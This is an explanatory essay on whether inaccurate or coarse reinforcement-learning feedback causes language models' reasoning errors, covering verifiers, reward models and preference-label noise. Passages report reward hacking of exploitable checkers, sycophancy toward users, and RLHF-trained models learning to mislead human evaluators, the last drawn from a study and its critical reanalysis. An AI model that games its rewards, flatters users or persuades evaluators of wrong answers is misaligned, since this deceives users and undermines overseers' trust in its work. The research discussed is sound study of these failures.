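# Whether the quality of reinforcement-learning feedback limits the reasoning errors of language models

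## The claim and how feedback reaches a model's reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Since about 2024, they have also used reinforcement learning to train their strongest models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score as feedback, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

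Models trained this way reason far better than their predecessors, but they still make mistakes. One explanation is that accurate scores are hard to get. People who judge answers disagree with each other and make errors. Automatic checkers misread correct answers and accept wrong ones. A single score often has to cover pages of working, and nobody has a reliable way to check much of what people want from a model. The claim is that models reason badly in the areas where nobody could reward good reasoning accurately enough, and that the lack of accurate rewards is the cause. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of this worry, that high-quality rewards become harder to build as models become more capable.

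"Reasoning error" covers wrong final answers, invalid reasoning steps, and confident claims that the reasoning does not support. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains this kind of training using the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A response that omits 2 gets the wrong answer, 75. A response that omits 2 and 7 but counts 9 as prime gets the right answer through invalid steps, because 3 + 5 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 is also 77. An example of an unsupported claim is a model confidently stating that n² + n + 41 is always prime after computing it for every n from 0 to 10 and getting a prime each time. The formula fails at n = 40, where it gives 41 × 41, but the claim would have been unsupported even if it had turned out true.

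The errors described here occur in models that reason far better than those of 2023. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best score was about 5% when the first version of the set came out in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

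But that score counts only wrong final answers. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and receives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The prompt also asks for an explanation, which receives no points. A model can therefore score highly despite weak steps in its reasoning, and there is some evidence that earlier models' solutions had them. At launch, models had solved three of the problems in total, and 量子位 notes that those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier systems looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every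 AI model* reports that, at an intermediate stage, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in use. Mathematicians mostly liked the solutions, but some complained of imprecise explanations.

Language models still give unsupported answers with confidence, although their wrong answers in mathematics have largely disappeared. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the newer model has a hallucination rate of 54% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, down from 60% for its predecessor. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so GPT-6.1 Sol gives a wrong answer about half the time when it lacks the correct one.

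### The training loop

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token. Rahman and colleagues report that Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 3.2 models on 9 trillion. The resulting base model assigns some probability to every possible solution of every problem, high for some and vanishingly low for others, even before reinforcement learning. Before that stage, many developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples.

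Lambert summarizes the next stage as a cycle of sampling answers, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating both steps on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

Sampling means that the model, called the policy in this role, writes several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because each token involves a random draw. Scoring assigns each response a number, the reward. The update then changes the model's weights slightly, so that responses with high rewards become more probable and responses with low rewards less probable. Lambert writes that the algorithm makes behaviors more likely when they correlate with correct answers, and this correlation is the only evidence it uses.

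The scoring step has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its output is the reward. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key, so a judge has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. For the sum of primes, a line of code pulls the final number out of the response and compares it with 77. For a programming task, the computer runs the program on a few test inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is as expected. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released openly in January 2025, made RLVR popular.

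A verifier is any program or model that judges whether a response is correct, and verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs, and nonsense for all others, would pass. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so may treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

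Both definitions depend on what "correct" means, which designers choose. Usually they mean that the final answer is right. Gupta and Joshi point out that if designers wanted valid reasoning instead, a right answer reached through flawed steps would be a false positive. The response that took 9 for a prime would then count as one.

Two measures of success recur in the literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k responses is. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, then

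$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

At p = 0.25, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is about 90%. Across a whole benchmark, the gain is usually smaller than this formula predicts from the average score, because a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others never. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports tests of the older GPT-5 Pro, which solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs and 17% in at least one of them. The second figure would have been about 23% if every problem had been equally hard for the model.

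Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples. If pass@k on a problem is near zero, the model produces almost no correct responses to reinforce, however good the verifier is.

### What one update does with a verdict

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It scores each response against the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

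$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

or, in words, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so as never to divide by zero.) A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up and a negative one pushes it down. Limits on how far a single update may move the policy keep the steps small.

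In a group of eight responses with two correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These values sum to zero across the eight responses, so they measure how each response compares with the rest of the group, not how good the group is overall.

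A mistaken verdict changes the numbers for everyone in the group:

| Verdicts on the eight responses | Number accepted | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong response accepted | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct response rejected | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A false positive changes the push on one wrong response from −0.58 to +1.29 and reduces the push on each of the two correct responses by about a quarter. A false negative changes the push on one correct response from +1.73 to −0.38, so training discourages it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from an idealized analysis of GRPO that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

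Suppose that one of the two correct responses in the original group added the right primes, and the other dropped 2 and 7 and put in 9. Both get an advantage of +1.73. The code extracts the answer, in Lambert's phrase, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and the verdict on that answer is the only measure of a response's quality in the formula. Standard GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token of a response, so the tokens that wrongly include 9 as a prime are reinforced as strongly as the tokens that correctly add 17 and 19. Over many problems this effect should partly cancel out, since bad arithmetic seldom produces the right total. How fully it cancels out is an empirical question that depends on how often bad steps lead to correct answers.

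The formula also provides no learning signal when all eight responses are wrong or all eight are right, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with puzzles on graphs and grids, the smaller models solved none in sixteen attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore had no correct answers to reinforce, and the researchers had to switch to larger models. It would be odd to blame the feedback for that, since the verifier would have rewarded a correct answer if the models had produced one.

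### Five complaints in one

The claim that feedback limits reasoning bundles together five complaints, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Feedback is noisy when some verdicts are wrong but in no pattern that the policy could learn to use. It is exploitable when the wrong verdicts follow a pattern that the policy can learn to trigger. Training then reinforces the behavior that triggers them, and researchers call the result reward hacking. A noisy checker and an exploitable one can have the same error rate, but Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

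Feedback may also be correct but coarse, applying to a whole response without identifying which steps earned the verdict. This is the main criticism that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made of outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. Or feedback may be absent, because nobody knows how to check the task easily and reliably. The AI researcher Jason Wei has generalized this into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has reported on how models behave when their work is hard to check.

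Lastly, the scoring rule may reward the wrong thing even when the verifier makes no mistakes. For example, FrontierMath, which is a test and not a training environment, gives zero points for both a wrong answer and no answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a policy under such a rule would encourage guessing.

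These feedback problems need very different remedies. More data can average out noise, but it also gives a policy more chances to find an exploit. Step-by-step rewards would help with coarse feedback but not with tasks that nobody can check. A perfect answer key would not change the model's incentive to guess.

### How to tell whether feedback is to blame

Three tests can separate the claim from its rivals.

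The most direct test is to change the feedback and keep the model. If the errors change with the quality of the rewards, feedback matters, at least over the range the experiment covers. Rahman and colleagues did this by giving incorrect answer labels to between 0% and 90% of the training problems. Llama models on mathematics, and Qwen models on the graph and grid puzzles, did worse on unseen problems once half or more of the labels were wrong. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept improving under noisy rewards. Such an experiment tests only the effect of the defect it introduces, in this case wrong labels, and not whether finer or more widely available feedback would help.

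The next test instead keeps the feedback fixed and varies the model. Rahman and colleagues trained different models on eight mathematics problems each, with the same algorithm and the same check against correct answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra mathematical pretraining gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, before its training reward leveled off at around step 300. A Llama model twice the size leveled off at step 55, with a gain of 10.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose problems of suitable difficulty for each model separately, and the models differ in more than pretraining. Still, the gains differed widely even though the rewards were equally accurate. The Llama models reached full marks on their training problems sooner than the Qwen models, but they did so by memorizing, and their reasoning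 often failed to justify their correct answers.

The hardest test to run is to make the feedback exact and see which errors remain, because the feedback must be exact about what the designers want, and very little feedback is. A program that generates arithmetic puzzles along with their solutions can judge final answers without error, but this feedback is coarse because it covers only the answer. Formal proof comes closer. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proof passes only if every step follows. But Gupta and Joshi caution that the checker certifies a proof of the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

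A test of this kind requires exact feedback during training, so one result from September 2026 does not qualify. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of a set of 68 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, restated in Lean so that a computer can verify a complete proof. No human has solved those problems either, and checking the model's answers exactly during the exam provides no evidence about the rewards used to train it.

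People who argue about feedback often conflate two claims. The weak claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some improvement in the rewards would remove some errors. The strong claim is that feedback is the limit, meaning that good enough rewards would remove most of the errors and little else would reduce them while the rewards stay as they are. An experiment can establish the weak claim and also count against the strong one. In a study by Xu that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, correcting the verdicts of a rule-based checker that had rejected correct answers raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46, but most of the errors remained.

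A defender of the strong statement could fairly reply that the repaired rewards were still based only on final answers. Fixing one defect leaves the other four, which may account for the remaining errors. This reply is legitimate only if the defender names a defect that someone could fix and measure. Otherwise, any error that remains after the feedback improves could be blamed on feedback that is still not good enough, and no result could count against the claim.

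How much weak feedback harms reasoning also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues took a Llama base model that failed to generalize when trained with scarce data, noisy labels or rewards without an answer key. They gave it more mathematical pretraining and then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. It then generalized in all three settings, even though the feedback was just as weak as before. An estimate of how much error is due to feedback therefore means little without specifying the model.

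## Preference data and the reward models trained on it

RLHF relies on comparisons because people find it hard to score a single response consistently. Raters still get tired, disagree with each other, and often cannot tell whether a proof is correct. Preference data therefore seems like the easiest place to argue that poor feedback limits reasoning, though most experiments on it measure how well models chat and only a few measure whether their reasoning is right.

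### How comparisons become a reward

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

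Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If 90% of people prefer the first response, the gap between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

The training data contains choices and no scores. For each comparison, the usual loss, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write it, is

$$L=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the rater chose y_w and rejected y_l. Take a reward model that already has the right gap of 2.20. A rater who agrees with it pushes the gap up with a force of 0.1 (one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice), and a rater who disagrees pushes it down with a force of 0.9. Nine raters agree for each one who disagrees, so the forces balance and the gap stays where it is.

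Now suppose that raters click the wrong button on a random 20% of comparisons. The better response wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the time. The forces now balance at a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, less than half the true one. In general, if the true preference is p and the flip rate is ε, the observed preference is

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The better response still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. But flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores, and they shrink large gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as 80% agreement, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A blunder that 99.9% of people would reject should lower a response's score by 6.91 points but lowers it by only 1.38, slightly more than the 1.05 for a flaw that 90% would reject.

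With enough data, purely random flips in preference labels shrink the reward gap between better and worse responses without reversing it, and developers can offset much of this shrinkage during training. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Under that objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e raised to the power of gap/β. With β = 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 9, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer can recover much of the difference by lowering β. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so shrinking all scores uniformly would not change its advantages.

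Real labels break both conditions. Each pair usually gets one label, so the reward model has to average over similar pairs, and a large network can memorize individual mistakes instead. Mistakes are also more likely on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected training loss into a part that fits the true label and a part that fits the wrong one, weighted by the chance of error on that example, so training mostly fits the wrong labels where errors are likely. If polish misleads raters into flipping the label on 60% of pairs that include a certain kind of invalid proof, a true preference of 0.9 for the valid proof becomes 0.42, and the invalid proof gets the higher score. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong order.

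### How noisy the labels are

Nobody has the true labels for a large preference dataset, so every published noise rate comes from comparing the labels with some other judgment. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which do not fit the pattern of the rest, and calculated the fraction of labels flagged. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in each pair with a separate reward model and counted how often the chosen one scored higher. In four of their five datasets, the chosen response scored higher only 70–80% of the time.

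| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pairs in which the other reward model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% | not tested |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% | 20–30% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% | not tested |
| SHP | people | 47.8% | not tested |

The columns measure slightly different things, since Cleanlab checked ratings in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback while the other reward model checked the order of pairs. Still, when estimates for the same dataset differ by a factor of three or more, they reflect the method as much as the labels. The SHP figure is also hard to believe. If 47.8% of its labels were randomly flipped, a true preference of 0.9 would appear as 0.52, and the dataset would be nearly useless. Cleanlab probably flags many labels that are merely hard to predict.

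Many labels are hard to predict because the two responses are about equally good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimated the preference probabilities in several public datasets and found that most comparisons in the PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback data are close calls. Two careful people can disagree about a close call without either making a mistake. The researchers model a rater as someone who judges carefully a fraction η of the time and otherwise picks at random. A random pick is right half the time, so a rater who is careless on 40% of comparisons produces the 20% flip rate in the example above.

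On these three datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels to judge reliably whether the rater was paying attention. The researchers suggest testing attention by showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same response. This needs fewer checks but doesn't test competence, since a rater who is fooled by the same invalid proof both times would pass.

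*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, gives the most informative figure for reasoning. Annotators produced verified labels for a set of comparisons using search engines, language models and code execution. People then labeled the same comparisons without language-model tools. Their labels matched the verified ones 81% of the time on objective questions, which were mostly fact-finding, mathematics, code and specialist knowledge, and 76% of the time on subjective ones. The 19% error rate on objective questions is close to the 20% in the worked example. However, the verified labels also came from people and could be wrong, and the paper gives no separate figure for mathematics.

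### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Afsharrad and colleagues did not need to know which grades were correct in the original data, because they added the noise themselves. They used HelpSteer2, in which people graded comparisons on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They replaced a share of the grades with random ones and trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting data. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The score is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and guessing would score about 0.5.

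| Grades replaced | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

The average falls by only four points when a quarter of the grades are replaced with random ones, but this reverses just about 11% of the comparisons, because three of the seven levels lie on the opposite side for any pair with a clear preference.

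Reasoning loses eight points when 25% of the grades are random, more than any other category. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that reasoning and difficult chat gain the most from clean grades, but the other reasoning scores make this hard to believe. The score rises again at 75%, and it is still 0.668 when every grade is random and the reward model has nothing to learn from. In a separate run, moving every grade by one level raised the reasoning score to 0.881, well above the score with clean grades. Swings this large suggest that the reasoning score depends on something other than the accuracy of the grades, perhaps a surface feature of the responses.

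The same reward models give a clearer result on RM-Bench, which scores mathematics and code separately. Trained on clean grades, they scored 0.558 on mathematics and 0.515 on code, barely better than guessing. Trained with a quarter of the grades random, they scored 0.556 and 0.518. The noise did no harm here because the models had learned almost nothing about correctness even from clean grades. Raters who grade helpfulness may not provide information about correctness, in which case cleaning their labels would not help reasoning much.

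Asking raters for more detail helped overall. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model, which uses only the direction of each preference, made 433 errors on RewardBench. A model that also used the strength of each preference made 282 errors after training on the same dataset.

### What careful curation achieved

The Skywork project is the largest public attempt to fix preference data. Liu, Zeng and their colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

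The team began with a small set of comparisons that human annotators had verified. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, with verified examples in the prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the result. They found the verified comparisons that this reward model got wrong, retrieved more like them, and repeated the process eight times. The team then filtered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human annotators, by checking whether the labels agreed with reward models trained in the earlier rounds, and sent many of the doubtful ones back to the language models.

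In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons gave no improvement over the small starting set. If the errors had been random, that much extra data should have averaged many of them out. The team also took comparisons discarded during curation, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them back. This raised their best reward model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels can only help if most of them were wrong, so much of the discarded data was misleading and not just noisy.

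Unlike most work on preferences, the project also tested whether the reward models recognize correct answers. On a benchmark of responses that are clearly right or wrong, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.4, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.4. Better labels therefore made a reward model much better at judging correctness. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult response pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.5 on reasoning and 78.6 on code. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through the problem before judging, scored 89.8 and 100 at its highest setting, though the reward model was slightly ahead in mathematics.

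Human annotators were necessary, at least with the language models of 2025. In an experiment on the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. In a further experiment, the gain from human annotation depended largely on the guidance and tools the annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. When they also had a description of what a good answer should contain, they added 1.1 points, and when they could also consult search engines, code execution and language models, they added 3.2.

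Liu and colleagues report that language models were more reliable than the human annotators on mathematics and coding questions, though the annotators were not experts in every subject. They give no figures for this. On objective questions as a whole, unaided language models agreed with the verified labels less often than unaided people did (75% against 81%). Both results can be true if the language models did badly at fact-checking. Annotators spent at most five minutes on a comparison, which may be enough to run a program but is not enough to check a long proof. For reasoning, the benefit of human feedback therefore seems to come largely from checking the answer, and a tool can do part of that checking.

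### Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark describes the feedback. It is less closely linked than it appears to the reasoning errors of the policy trained on that feedback.

The classic result concerns training too hard against an imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimized policies against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and fitted the gold score with

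$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and are fitted separately for each formula (this β is not the penalty strength above). Roughly, α reflects how much real quality the proxy captures, and β reflects how quickly its errors come to dominate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, further training lowers the gold score. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, so a better reward model did raise the limit in this experiment. However, the tasks were general instructions, and the gold standard was another reward model, not a check for valid reasoning.

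Noam Razin and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model's accuracy alone does not determine how well a policy learns from it. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, but the policy also needs the scores of its own responses to differ enough to learn from. Suppose a policy writes right and wrong solutions equally often. A reward model that gives every right solution 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 is perfectly accurate, but the average reward can rise by only 0.01, so the training signal is weak. A reward model that usually gives right solutions 1 and wrong ones 0, but occasionally swaps them, is less accurate but provides a much stronger signal in the right direction. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is, and that a reward model can work well for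 one policy and poorly for another. Their theorem covers the standard RLHF objective. GRPO differs because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small differences in score.

The Skywork team's results fit both findings. The team trained two policies with four reward models of increasing accuracy and averaged the policies' scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Training after pretraining | Reward model's average on seven tests | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
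|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| + older Skywork model (Llama, 8B) | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| + older Skywork model (Gemma, 27B) | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| + Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B) | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| + Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

More accurate reward models trained better policies in both families. The least accurate one left the Llama policy worse than it was without reinforcement learning, but improved the Qwen policy by almost six points. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiments with noisy answer labels, how much weak feedback hurt depended on the model being trained. All four benchmarks test chat, so the table does not show whether either policy reasoned better.

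Other policy experiments have the same gap. Pan and colleagues measured only the policies' safety when they compared training with and without a method that leaves suspicious labels out of the reward model's training data. In their tests with added noise, the method reduced the reward model's squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF by about a third, from 0.089 to 0.057. The policies became somewhat safer, with a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful requests rising from 0.727 to 0.745.

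Djuhera and colleagues measured mathematics performance before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their Llama model scored 12.1% on the MATH competition problems before this training and between 14.9% and 22.7% afterwards, depending on which of five datasets they used. Scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, changed little, from 43.3% before to between 41.5% and 43.8% after. These results show that preference data can improve some kinds of reasoning, but they do not isolate the effect of label quality, because the datasets also differ in size and in how much mathematics they contain. The researchers also built a mixture that left out noisy and redundant comparisons. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks. This comparison is closer to a test of quality,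 although the mixture also changed the balance of tasks.

Sometimes the policy, the language model being trained, ranks answers more accurately than the reward model used to train it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a comparison in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The policy favored the correct answer by 5.5 points, as measured by how training had shifted the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Training on that comparison would teach the policy a mistake it was not inclined to make. The case illustrates how faulty feedback could cause reasoning errors, but it is one example, and the paper does not report how often such cases occur in reasoning tasks.

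### Raters who prefer agreement

Raters' preference for agreeable answers does more harm than careless rating errors because it always biases the ratings in the same direction. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it acts like a bonus added to the score of any answer that supports the user's opinion. Suppose a correct answer should score 2.2 points more than a wrong one, but the bonus is 3 points. The wrong answer then wins by 0.8 points whenever the user believes it, and a policy can learn to agree with users to earn the bonus. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy.

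In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed a public set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

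Flattery becomes a reasoning error when a model accepts a false premise and argues for it. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested for this in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered problems from that year's mathematics competitions to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may do better. The test also cannot show what causes this behavior. Human raters may have rewarded agreement, but the behavior could also come from training only on true statements, which would do little to teach a model to doubt them, even if the verifier never made a mistake.

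### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

If raters reward answers that convince them, a model might learn to convince without learning to be right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), where they trained models to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and to write programs. RLHF made the models better at persuading human evaluators but no better at the tasks. After RLHF, the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programs.

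*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts reanalysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, found serious flaws in the original paper's setup. On the story task, the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. But the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but not the story, so it could score only whether the argument sounded good. Trained on this reward, the policies picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

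The original paper's first author told the three researchers that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The researchers reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper mentions neither the missing story nor the cuts. The researchers found milder cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were incomplete and programs were limited to 384 tokens.

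They then fixed the story task by giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

To separate the causes, the researchers kept the newer model and the other changes but restored the two flaws. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story was essential for learning the right answers. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, a pattern that had been the sign of reward hacking in the original experiment. The researchers attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but it disappeared while the information was still missing, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have contributed. They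 did not test these two changes separately.

The reanalysis also leaves much of the original paper untested. It repaired only the story task with a general-purpose reward model, not the version with a task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The central finding, that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, came from human evaluators. The reanalysis included no new human study, and nobody has repeated that measurement with the flaws removed. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and disputes only whether the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

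Unlike most tasks in work on preference data, the story task has right and wrong answers, so the jump to 72% is a real reduction in errors. Better feedback may not be the cause, because the repair gave the story to the policy as well as to the reward model, and a policy that does not receive the story could not answer the questions even with perfect rewards. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which the policy always receives the full story and only the reward model's access to it varies.

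## Checkers that give wrong verdicts

RLVR replaces the human judge with an answer key or a set of tests, but the program that applies them also makes mistakes. These mistakes are easier to study than those of human raters because researchers can compare the program's verdicts with known correct answers, add false verdicts on purpose, and count the reasoning errors that follow.

### How often verifiers err, and in which direction

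Answer checkers that follow fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on mathematics, at least 99% of the responses these checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7–14% of correct responses on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct responses. Many of these rejections stem from how the answer is written. In one audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on inputs it was meant to handle. Two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on half of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

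Another audit examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected responses, so it is not the checker's false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a policy is right 80% of the time and its checker rejects 10.4% of correct responses and all incorrect ones, about 29% of the rejections are mistakes. This share grows as the policy improves, even if the checker stays the same.

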